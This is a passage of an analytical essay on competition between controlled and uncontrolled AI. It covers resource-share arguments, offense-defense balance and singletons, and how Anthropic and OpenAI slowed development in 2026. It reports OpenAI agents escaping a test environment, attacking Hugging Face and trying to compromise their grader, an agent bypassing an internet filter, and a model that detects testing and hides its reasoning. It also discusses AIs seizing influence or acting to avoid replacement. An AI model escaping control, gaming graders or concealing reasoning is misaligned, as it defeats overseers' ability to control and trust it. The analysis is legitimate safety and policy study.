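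Threats and reckless risks can also favour a minority. A group with 1% of resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the holders of the other 99% can't copy the threat because it would destroy what they want to keep. Christiano had no strong view on how serious this was, but he could imagine it being a big deal. He was less concerned about groups that take reckless risks, because he thought it was easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident.

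AIs with clearly stated goals might also merge into one efficient coalition while humans struggle to form 99 equally good ones, though Christiano thought people had adequate ways to cooperate. He also considered influence over simulated civilisations. He found this strange but didn't think it obviously broke the assumption.

Finally, people care about things other than the distant future. Suppose humans hold 99% of resources but invest only a tenth of them in long-run influence, while an AI invests everything. The AI then has 1 ÷ (1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of the total investment. In an earlier essay, quoted in *Should we expect the future to be good*, Christiano argued that "those who care most strongly about the future" shape it disproportionately. He offered this as a reason for optimism, but it applies equally to an AI that cares only about the future. He thought the AI would gain this advantage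 only once, because the tenth that humans invest can grow as fast as the AI's resources.

Christiano concluded that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to use as a starting point. Some readers concluded from the same list that it is mostly false. Taylor's proof makes the disagreement easier to follow, because it requires a fixed total and players whose identities make no difference. Identities do matter in a plague that kills people and leaves machines running, and the total is not fixed in a war that destroys much of what both sides want. The assumption is therefore much safer to rely on for competition over money or computing power than for competition that includes violence.

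### Strategies that people do not understand

Wei Dai, who thinks correctability and competitiveness are at odds, doubted that a careful AI could find its rival's strategies at all. The uncontrolled rival plans towards a long-run goal with superhuman skill, whereas the careful AI follows its owner's shorter-term wishes, so the owner has to do the long-run planning.

Dai compared her position to playing chess against a superhuman program. A player may see that the program is taking better positions, but this doesn't help him unless he lets a program of his own choose all his moves. The owner may also fail to notice that something is valuable, such as a technology that takes many years to develop.

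Christiano answered that the careful AI doesn't need a long-run goal of its own, because it can look for strategies that would help with many different goals. Its owner doesn't have to understand its reasoning either, as long as she can judge, with help from other AI systems, whether its actions serve her. If she expects that what other people are gathering will be more useful, she will want her own AI to gather it too.

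His answer works only if the owner gives up most of the planning. She keeps control of the aim, and perhaps of an off switch, but not of the individual moves. A majority that insisted on approving every step would still be held back by human speed, and couldn't match the rival's strategy however much it owned.

The comparison with chess also makes delegation look safer than it is. A player can easily tell whether his program is trying to win, but an owner may not be able to tell whether her AI is gathering influence for her or for itself. Still, owners who hold 99% of resources can compete somewhat less effectively than the rival and keep their majority for quite a long time, as long as the rival can outgrow them but not attack them.

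### Attacks that hurt one side more

An uncontrolled AI could start wars, spread diseases or cut off food supplies. It doesn't eat or breathe, so such attacks might hurt its opponents much more than they hurt it. Copying these attacks would be useless to the majority.

Christiano replied that machines have weaknesses too, since they depend on power stations, chip factories and other complicated infrastructure, and it isn't clear which side is more vulnerable. In an emergency, people could isolate themselves, or even put some humans into storage and revive them afterwards, though he was almost certain nobody would need to go that far. He also pointed out that a majority can stop a minority's attack rather than copy it.

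*AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* examines whether aligned AI systems could stop hostile ones when both are powerful enough to take over the world. Defenders have to protect many weak points, while an attacker needs to exploit only one. A defensive AI also acts for a person, company or government that must obey the law, whereas a hostile AI can spread to any server it can hack and pay people with stolen money. Defenders' advantages include legitimate funds, large staffs, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. A government could also loosen the rules for defensive AI, but that might itself threaten citizens.

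The table gives the analysis's estimates of which side has the advantage in each domain, which it labels as speculative.

| Domain | Balance today | What could help defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours attack | Rapid detection, vaccines that spread from person to person |
| Computer security | Moderately favours attack | Mathematically verified software, automatic patching |
| Persuading large populations | Unclear, perhaps favours attack | AI tools that check claims and spot manipulation |
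| Persuading one person | Unclear | AI advisers that warn of manipulation |
| Physical attack | Depends on the situation | Surveillance, hardened infrastructure, faster response |
| Gaining resources through business | Uncertain | Filling profitable niches before a hostile AI does |

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance (pt. 1)* goes further and calls the idea of a single balance a misconception. This matters because an attacker can choose where to attack. Suppose that computer security has three independent layers of defence, each of which misses one attack in ten, while biology has only one such layer. An attack on computers would get through one time in 1,000 and a biological attack one time in ten. Adding a fourth layer to computer security would make nobody safer, because the attacker would choose biology. The analysis calls the general rule the "single domain theorem":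 the whole defence fails if attackers can win in any one domain sufficient for a takeover.

Poor odds might not deter an AI either. The analysis cites the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model that expects its developers to replace it within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of success. Much weaker systems could therefore attack the majority, which might not know in advance that it had an opponent.

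Effective defence may also conflict with keeping AI under control. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* proposes that, to protect people indefinitely, a defensive AI needs every capability an attacker would need. With the same resources, it could do the same damage. If that is correct, a majority weakens its defence by limiting what its own systems can do, but lifting those limits creates another possible attacker.

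The thesis seems too strong for some domains. A good air filter stops a virus even if its designer has no idea how to make one, and verified software has no known bugs of the kind that verification rules out, no matter who looks for them. The thesis is more convincing for tasks such as finding a hidden AI or predicting its plans, where the defender has to think of whatever the attacker might think of.

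### Rivals that only want to grow

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a July 2025 talk that even with perfect alignment and no violence, some rivals might have an advantage simply because of what they want. He distinguished this problem from an arms race, though people often confuse the two. In an arms race, both sides would gain if both stopped, so they have a reason to make an agreement, and Carlsmith was optimistic that better technology would make such agreements easier.

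He was less optimistic about what he called "locust-like" values. A locust-like agent wants to consume resources and grow as fast as possible, rather than use the resources for something else. Suppose an agent that reaches a new galaxy can burn all of it to get to the next one 1% faster. Nobody who wanted to use the galaxy for something, whether happy people or paperclips, would do that. A paperclip maximiser would agree to a rule against it, but a locust-like agent would gain nothing from the rule, because it wants to burn things.

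Small differences in speed add up over such distances. Light takes about 2.5 million years to reach us from the Andromeda galaxy. On a journey that long, a traveller who is 1% faster arrives about 25,000 years earlier, so the slower one would still arrive second even with a head start of a few centuries.

Locusts are an extreme case, but Carlsmith gave several others. A rival may be willing to lie and steal. It may use methods that cause great suffering, or not stop to ask whether they do. It may not care whether its successors share its values, and so skip the checks that others make. A rival would keep these advantages even if aligning an AI took no effort, because they come from what it values, not from how hard it is to give an AI those values.

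Someone in the audience suggested forbidding locusts and allowing everyone else. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if only a narrow range of values caused trouble, but said one would have to check the other cases too. He admitted that his argument is slightly unfair, because he can choose the most competitive values imaginable and then show that good values lose to them. Real rivals might have values that are bad but no more competitive than ours. Still, he thought there would be pressure toward locust-like values, since an agent that wants power for its own sake has an edge over one that wants it for something else.

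A commenter on the transcript objected that if settlers can easily defend a galaxy they have already reached, locusts can't drive them out. The commenter put the chance that space favours defenders at about 80%, and concluded that leaving locusts alone would lose only about 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith had said in the talk that other people's confidence on this point surprised him. Nobody has evidence about warfare between galaxies, so the 80% is best treated as one person's guess.

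The same logic applies to a rival on Earth, where defence is less certain and distances are small. An AI that puts everything it earns into growth gains the one-time advantage Christiano described. If it is also willing to use methods the majority refuses, it grows faster for as long as those methods work. Carlsmith answered that the best futures probably require limiting competition a good deal, even though whoever limits it could be dangerous.

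### Does the majority need a single authority?

If defence holds, a rival that starts with 1% of resources and grows no faster than anyone else keeps about 1%. The majority then loses very little by leaving it alone, so it doesn't follow that the majority must stop every uncontrolled rival.

If one successful attack can ruin everyone, the rival's share hardly matters. If there is a 1% chance of such an attack each year, the chance of ruin within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Ten rivals, each with a yearly chance of 0.1%, are about as dangerous as one with 1%. The majority's 99% is safe in Taylor's game because the total never shrinks, but here an attack can reduce the total to nothing.

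The majority's resources help only if they reduce the yearly chance that a less constrained rival prevails. If that chance starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the total risk never exceeds about 18%. If it stays constant, even at a low level, the rival's success eventually becomes nearly certain.

The most thorough way to reduce such a risk is a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that a singleton's top decision-maker can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine.

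A singleton needn't be a government. Bostrom gives the example of a moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people follow it and can check on each other, everyone else has an incentive to join. A singleton could also contain many independent groups with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and interfere so little that people would hardly notice it.

Bostrom's earlier essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) has nearly the same structure as the competition argument. He imagined minds that give up leisure, and perhaps consciousness, to become more productive. A country that protected people who still enjoyed life would be less productive than its rivals and would eventually lose to them. He concluded that only a singleton could prevent this, because it has no outside competitors.

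But he thought a singleton could not prevent every competitor with the wrong values from arising, and that trying might require a static society which forbade people to experiment or improve themselves. Many of these competitors would be harmless or useful. He preferred to change the conditions of competition rather than remove them all, for instance by taxing the most ruthlessly productive and subsidising the rest. If an unconstrained rival's wealth grows by 12% a year and everyone else's by 10%, a yearly tax of 1.8% on the rival's wealth is enough to keep its share from growing.

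The majority could take a middle position between ignoring rivals and eliminating them by policing only attacks and large concentrations of resources. It would stop anyone who tried to make a plague or seize a power grid, and step in when an uncontrolled actor's share of computing power passed some limit. Below that limit, uncontrolled actors could do what they liked within the law. This fits Christiano's remark that a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad.

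The limit has to leave time to act. Suppose inspectors step in when a rival has 5% of all resources, and a rival that now has 1% doubles its resources relative to everyone else's every year. It will reach the limit in about two years and five months, so yearly inspections would have two chances to catch it before then. If it doubles every month, it will reach the limit in about ten weeks. Policing would then have to speed up too, probably by relying on AI systems that the majority would also have to keep under control.

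Whether this policing amounts to a singleton depends partly on how the term is defined. Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as one, so an alliance that reliably stopped all serious threats would come close, even if it left taxes and borders to its members. Two blocs that each policed their own territory would not be a singleton. Their arrangement could last if policing took few resources, because neither would gain much by giving it up. But if policing slowed their research considerably, each would be tempted to relax the rules, and the original competition would resume between the blocs.

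The middle position also assumes that serious attacks need a lot of resources. If a few people with an ordinary laboratory could kill everyone, a limit on computing power would not stop them, and the majority would have to watch everybody. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave the extreme example of vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that might let someone with few resources destroy everything unless the majority policed everywhere.

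A singleton with that much reach would itself be very dangerous. If one country adopts a ruinous system, its neighbours can overtake it, intervene, take in its refugees or provide a better example. As Bostrom points out, a bad singleton has no neighbours, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever. An attempt to create one by force could also start the kind of war it was meant to prevent. The majority can make attacks harder with better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software, so that fewer people have the resources to carry one out and need to be watched.

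## What has happened when careful developers slowed down?

Anthropic and OpenAI each slowed down more than once in 2026 without waiting for their rivals to do the same. As with waiting periods, how much a slowdown set the company back depended on whether it delayed customers or the company's own research.

| When (2026) | Developer | What stopped | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | The company's own research |
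| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning on its newest models | Sales of existing models |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Work on less capable models |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of some newer ones | Small-scale research and other releases |
| For 14 days after it trains each frontier model | Anthropic | Using the model to make later ones more capable | Using it for safety and security work |

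### Four months without Mythos

Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article that quotes the post, criticizes him for making the point only months after the event. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote more generally that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission.

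Anthropic didn't choose all of its delays that summer. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) cites a CNBC report that a White House export restriction forced the company to halt for two weeks before it got limited permission to release Mythos 5. Its total loss for the period therefore overstates the loss caused by its own caution. That caution also worked imperfectly. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got into Mythos the day Anthropic announced it in April.

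Anthropic mainly gave up a commercial lead. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models inside the company for months, and an unreleased model can still write code and run experiments for its developer. Rivals also can't train on its answers without access to it. A developer that holds back a model may therefore keep its research lead while losing customers.

### Two stops at OpenAI

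OpenAI paused because its own systems had misbehaved. In July, about 1,200 of its agents broke out of the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the agents tried to compromise the system grading them. About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. The firm calls the incident the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured test.

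OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning and work on Astra, its next model, and slowing other development. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI stopped training aimed at deployment for two weeks, delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September.

The second stop came after an agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). News that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra came within days. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed about eight weeks after the incident.

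OpenAI says that its pauses came "at a real competitive cost". They almost certainly slowed it down, but it is less clear by how much. A developer that paused for two weeks each year would lose about 4% of its time, and at that rate it would take many years to lose a lead of several months. If incidents forced a two-week pause every quarter, the loss would be about 15%.

OpenAI paused twice in the third quarter with no visible loss of market position at the time. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI and others, partly because Astra was impressive. The comparison rules out a sudden collapse, but it doesn't show whether the pauses set OpenAI back, because Astra was largely finished before they began and OpenAI might have gained even more without them.

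A careless rival might have kept training after the same incidents and saved those weeks. But it would have been training with agents that had just escaped their test environment. The saved time would help the rival only if the next escape did it no serious harm.

### Six weeks in November, and fourteen days each time

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

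Anthropic continued small-scale research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mostly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), and was moving more than 100 others. These are a few per cent of its roughly 5,300 employees, but they come from the teams that build the models. The company now requires its most sensitive training and inference to run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access.

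A developer that delays a training run by six weeks loses all six weeks of progress if it does nothing in the meantime. If it continues its research, it can start the delayed run with better algorithms. If algorithms and training compute contribute equally to progress, and work on algorithms continues at full speed, the developer loses about three weeks. Anthropic kept only small-scale research going and moved people away from it, so it probably lost between three and six weeks, which is between a quarter and a half of a three-month lead.

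Anthropic's rivals did not stop with it. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on Freedom Bunker, a site that republishes other outlets' articles, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither company used the delay to build these models, because both had trained them before anyone outside Anthropic could have noticed it. Any advantage to rivals would appear in 2027, when Anthropic's next model arrives later than it otherwise would have.

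Anthropic also put general releases of some newer models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Before the hold, it released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Under the 14-day rule, Anthropic waits two weeks after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. During that time, it can still use the model for alignment, security and safety work. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment that gives people time to study the new model before it helps to build its successor.

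The rule should cost much less than 14 days of progress, because the previous model can do the same research in the meantime. If research with the new model goes 20% faster than with the old one, using the old one for 14 days loses

14 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.2) ≈ 2.3 days

A developer loses more time by waiting when the jump between generations is larger. If the new model doubled the pace of research, the same wait would set the developer back seven days. The wait is also most useful after a large jump, because that is when people most need time to examine the model.

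### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that wants to sell shares in the United States has to describe the risks to its business in a prospectus, and it can be sued if the prospectus misleads investors. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and 93 of its 335 pages covered risk factors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, one risk was that the company's own precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept no such limits. This is the first premise of the competition argument.

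The legal setting makes the admission sincere but not very informative. Companies list remote risks because leaving one out is dangerous and including it has no downside. "Could slow" might mean a loss of 1% or of half, and Anthropic gave no figure. A rival with no interest in safety would have no reason to write such a sentence, so the admission can't show whether Anthropic's competitors expect to gain.

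Anthropic had also disclosed the pretraining delay in its prospectus, five weeks before Amodei's essay made it news. It told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to make its weights harder to steal. Tech Trenches quotes the passage and says Anthropic presented the same fact to two audiences, as a risk before the listing and as a sign of leadership after it.

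In a draft IPO filing that Reuters reviewed in September, Anthropic said it believed the market would reward reliable and secure AI systems. But it also called its safety work "resource-intensive" and said the returns on it were unclear, according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. Both statements can be true if customers pay for some safety measures and not for others.

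Earlier that month Anthropic had disclosed that safety work took about 6% of its AI-research computing power in one sampled week in July. Setting aside that much slows capability research only a little. If computing power for experiments has the same square-root effect that Cotra assumes for labour, giving up 6% slows algorithmic progress by about 3%, and raising the share to 12% would slow it by roughly another 3%. The 6% figure covers only that week and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work.

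Delays could do more damage than this. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before the filing came from models less than six months old, and the draft described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down alone beyond admitting outside evaluators, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research. The pretraining delay is a partial exception to his first point, since Anthropic made that decision alone. It was willing to give up some weeks, but evidently not to slow down for as long as the danger lasts.

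### Whether the cost shows

So far, developers' revenue, rankings and share prices provide little evidence about whether slowing down hurts them.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026, while it was holding Mythos back, and by 45%, to $16.8 billion, in the third, after it had released the model. This doesn't show that holding models back helps sales, since the company had other products to sell. Mowshowitz lists several reasons for the slowdown, including a run of Opus models that people disliked, strong competition from Astra and possibly the season. Only one of his reasons is a safety measure, Anthropic's rule that it keeps Fable customers' data for a time.

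Even a substantial loss would be hard to see against swings like these. Suppose revenue kept growing by 45% a quarter, and a six-week delay pushed the whole curve back by six weeks. Revenue would then be lower in every later quarter by

1 − 1.45^(−6/13) ≈ 16%

At the third quarter's level, this would be about $2.6 billion a quarter. But growth fell by 100 percentage points from one quarter to the next, apparently for ordinary commercial reasons, so an outsider could not pick out a 16% difference from the accounts.

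Rankings can't show how the delay affected Anthropic's position. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index in November, ahead of the best models from Google and OpenAI, but Anthropic had not yet begun training the model it delayed. Even once that model has a score, there will be no score to compare it with for the model Anthropic would have trained in November.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of 30 November. Tech Trenches takes this as a sign that investors didn't see the six-week delay as a cost, but admits that a stock-index provider was adding the company that day, which forces some funds to buy. A bigger problem is that investors could read about the delay from October, before the shares began trading, so most of its effect should already have been in the price. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell on news that Anthropic, as a security measure, was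 replacing outside software with programs it had written with Claude's help, according to Mynavi News.

Outsiders can't confirm the pause either. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Anthropic decides when its security is good enough to begin. Tech Trenches makes the same complaint about the 14-day rule, because the company itself decides what counts as capability work and what counts as safety work. The newsletter accepts that something changed, because a false statement in a prospectus is legally risky. Evaluators with employee-like access, whom Anthropic has begun to admit, might be able to check both the pause and the rule.

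Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more systematic way to check whether a company has slowed down. Each company would log every job on its chips, with the computing time, user, model and data. It would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish each category's share of its computing power. In their example, a developer going at full speed uses 66% of its computing power for capability research, while one that has slowed down uses 20% for that research and 51% for serving customers.

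They concede that the basic version isn't robust enough, because companies would have strong reasons to disguise capability research as something else. They think extra auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. An error of that size couldn't hide a fall from 66% to 20%, but it could hide a small shift towards safety work. Logs would also show whether a big pretraining run started in November or January, but not when the company had meant to start or what it would have earned by starting then.

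### When a whole country slows down

If Anthropic alone slows down, OpenAI and Google are best placed to benefit, so the United States keeps its position. China becomes the rival if all the American developers slow down together. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that some opponents of a slowdown say Chinese companies would then speed past. President Trump is the most prominent of these opponents. Kitson's article also includes a warning that American restrictions on domestic laboratories may give Chinese competitors an advantage.

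In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, published an analysis of what a slowdown would do to Chinese AI. It starts from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. IFP, an American think tank, estimates from past trends that this alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about half that, and IFP attributes about 6.5 months of China's catching up to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one.

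ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", which in cycling means riding close behind someone to avoid the wind. A follower can also buy older training data cheaply, read about techniques that others have shown to work, or steal secrets.

These estimates give a value for *c*, which in the earlier catch-up formula is the share of a leader's slowdown that passes to the follower. If copying closes half the gap between where a follower's own resources would put it and where the leader is, a two-month slowdown by the leader sets the follower back one month, so *c* is about one half.

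Giving up computing power also shortens a developer's lead less than it might seem, since each step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead and every doubling adds the same amount, each doubling adds 3.25 months. The table shows where the American lead would settle if American developers gave up part of the computing power they use for capability research and Chinese developers changed nothing.

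| Share given up | Remaining advantage | Lead from computing power alone | Lead if copying recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 50% | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 70% | 4.8 times | 7.4 months | 3.7 months |
| 90% | 1.6 times | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

The third row is close to the drop from 66% to 20% in Dean and Larsen's example. In that case, the United States would lose almost half its lead but stay ahead, which is consistent with ChinaTalk's conclusion about this kind of restriction.

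ChinaTalk treats longer waits before release separately and is more optimistic about them. Suppose American developers hold every new model for six extra months while using it internally, and this delays Chinese developers by three months. Chinese models would then be ten months behind the best American system instead of seven, which would make the United States safer in a race towards superintelligence. But they would be only four months behind the best American model on sale, which would leave the United States more exposed in the market. ChinaTalk accepts that American companies would lose revenue, but doubts that much of it would go to Chinese ones.

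These estimates are rough. Epoch dates models by their public release, and ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because American companies hold models back while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. Other estimates are lower. Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch figure of about four months for the gap between closed models and open ones, which anybody can download and many of which come from China. ChinaTalk says that evidence on how much distillation helps is scarce, and IFP relies on experiments that the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model.

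The share that copying recovers is also changing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways round them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' exchanges as training data. A developer can hide a model's reasoning, but whoever is running the model can still see its actions, such as edits to files. Chinese developers seem to have copied most in coding, which is also where they are closest behind.

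If the defences work, the American lead should grow from about 7 months towards 13. But Chinese developers would then depend much less on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them less. Each month of delay would shorten the lead by a full month.

The claim that customers wouldn't switch to Chinese models is also open to doubt. Open models handled more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, in August, up from 13% in April, according to Yeni Şafak. Moonshot, a Chinese company, sells Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Customers had moved a lot of cheap work, but Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending on Vercel.

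Amodei doesn't think the lead justifies a full stop. He calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants export controls on chips to continue alongside talks with China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critic of Anthropic agrees that there are other ways to restrain China and that the American advantage is large enough for reasonable precautions.

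### Stopping alone

In the autumn of 2026, some people who think AI might kill everyone argued about whether a company should stop even if its rivals continue. The blogger Scott Alexander gave the name SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", to the view that it should. Under SURA, as he defines it, companies that worry about alignment must stop regardless of what others do, their employees should quit, and countries that share the worry should restrict AI even if other countries don't. His post "Against SURA" opposes all three positions.

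Alexander favours a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He expects that it probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance lies in what he calls Plan C, in which there is no global pause. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the companies that care about alignment build as long a lead as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together, put all their effort into making one system safe, and release it just before the others catch up. If those companies stop now, nobody will be left to carry out the plan.

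Whether Alexander is right depends on Plan C's chances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and that people have a 90% chance of surviving if it does. Suppose also that stopping unilaterally raises the chance of a pause to 15% by alarming the public, but cuts the chance of surviving without a pause by an eighth.

| Chance of surviving without a pause | Overall chance if careful companies continue | Overall chance if they stop |
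|---|---|---|
| 40%, falling to 35% if they stop | 45% | 43% |
| 10%, falling to 8.75% if they stop | 18% | 21% |

Someone who thinks safety work in a race is nearly hopeless should want careful developers to stop, and someone more hopeful should want them to continue. The difference between the two rows comes from how difficult alignment is and has little to do with competition.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that Plan C may be all there is, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that stopping hurts Plan C on balance. He argues that people who resign from a laboratory and explain why can make the remaining companies more careful, and that a company that stops advancing capabilities also stops using up the time everyone has left. He thinks the second number in each row of the table might not fall at all. He adds that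 an extreme version of SURA could do harm, and that the practical differences between the two sides are smaller than they look.

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a different objection to Plan C, which he considers much the same as the openly nationalistic argument for racing. The reasoning in both is that AI is dangerous, we are the good people, and so we must get there first. He would rather judge a strategy by what would happen if everybody used it, including people who wrongly believe they are good. If every developer that trusted itself followed Plan C, they would all speed up. He says he has only medium confidence in his view.

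Plan C does badly on Buterin's test, but that doesn't answer the claim that a careful developer loses by stopping. A rule that would be good if everyone followed it can still ruin a developer that follows it alone. A conditional pause is meant to avoid this, because a developer that promises to stop if the others stop can't lose its position by keeping its word. Anthropic made a promise of this kind earlier in the year, and Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept" because some rival would always refuse. Such a pledge is more useful if rivals can see each other stop, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and logs like those Dean and Larsen propose might allow this. Joint promises are legally risky in the United States, where Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat them as an agreement between competitors to restrict output.

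The length of the lead also limits what anyone can achieve by stopping while rivals continue. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers the American lead too short for the years of safety work it thinks necessary. The earlier figures support this. If every American developer stopped completely and China carried on at its current pace, a seven-month lead would last 14 months with *c* at one half. If defences against copying had raised the lead to 13 months and reduced *c* to zero, it would last 13 months. Copying affects both the size of the lead and how fast it shrinks, and on these assumptions the two effects nearly cancel.

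If all American developers stopped together, they could therefore have about a year for safety work, or less if Chinese developers use their own AI to speed up research. A single company a few months ahead of its nearest American rival would have only those few months, because the rival would not need to slow down. That is long enough to secure a model's weights or fix a known fault. Safety work that takes three years would require China to slow down too.

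## Why do developers keep or drop constraints their rivals lack?

If control is a competitive disadvantage, careful developers are likely to loosen their limits when less constrained rivals start to gain ground. Three of the leading developers have written plans for this.

### Rules that depend on rivals

Large developers publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and which safeguards a model with those abilities needs. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its version, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it wouldn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Rodriguez (2026), who presents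 a podcast for 80,000 Hours, calls this a company writing competitive pressure into its own rules.

There is a reasonable argument for the clause when the danger is misuse. If two models are equally good at helping someone make a weapon and only one has safeguards, criminals will use the other. The safeguards then protect hardly anybody, but still annoy biologists by blocking some of their harmless questions.

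The argument fails when the danger is losing control of the system. Suppose a reckless rival runs a system with a 5% chance of escaping human control, and a careful company responds by dropping its checks and running a system with the same risk. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one system escapes rises to almost 10%. OpenAI's condition about severe harm ought to rule out such a response, but OpenAI decides whether its own adjustment meets the condition.

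Google DeepMind makes a similar reservation in its 2025 framework. The company says that some measures do society much less good unless every relevant developer takes them, so whether it adopts them may depend on what the others do. This reasoning fits protection against theft fairly well, since a thief who wants a powerful model will steal one from whichever company guards its models worst.

Clauses like these have no effect as long as all the leading developers are about equally careful. But a single careless release could give several companies a reason to loosen their constraints at the same time, and the failing grades DeepSeek and Zhipu AI received on a safety index suggest that careless developers aren't rare.

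OpenAI's best-known decisions of 2026, its pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, were cautious. But competition can still affect how a company reads unclear evidence, even if it follows its written rules. According to Rodriguez, safety testers found that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

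### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had made the strictest promise. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it would stop developing more capable models if it couldn't make them adequately safe, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that promise in the third version of the policy, which took effect in February 2026. That month, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

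Anthropic adopted the competition argument as company policy. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) made an earlier, more general case for changing such rules. He compared early safety commitments to the first rough version of a product, which a company releases to find and fix its faults. Mature risk management could take decades to develop. He suggested that critics focus less on how rigorous the commitments are and more on how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the questions they leave open. He later joined Anthropic.

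That defence works best when a company has learned something about the risk or the safeguard. For example, it might find that a test flags harmless models and replace that test with a better one. But Anthropic dropped the pledge mainly because of what its competitors would do, and that reason will probably always be available.

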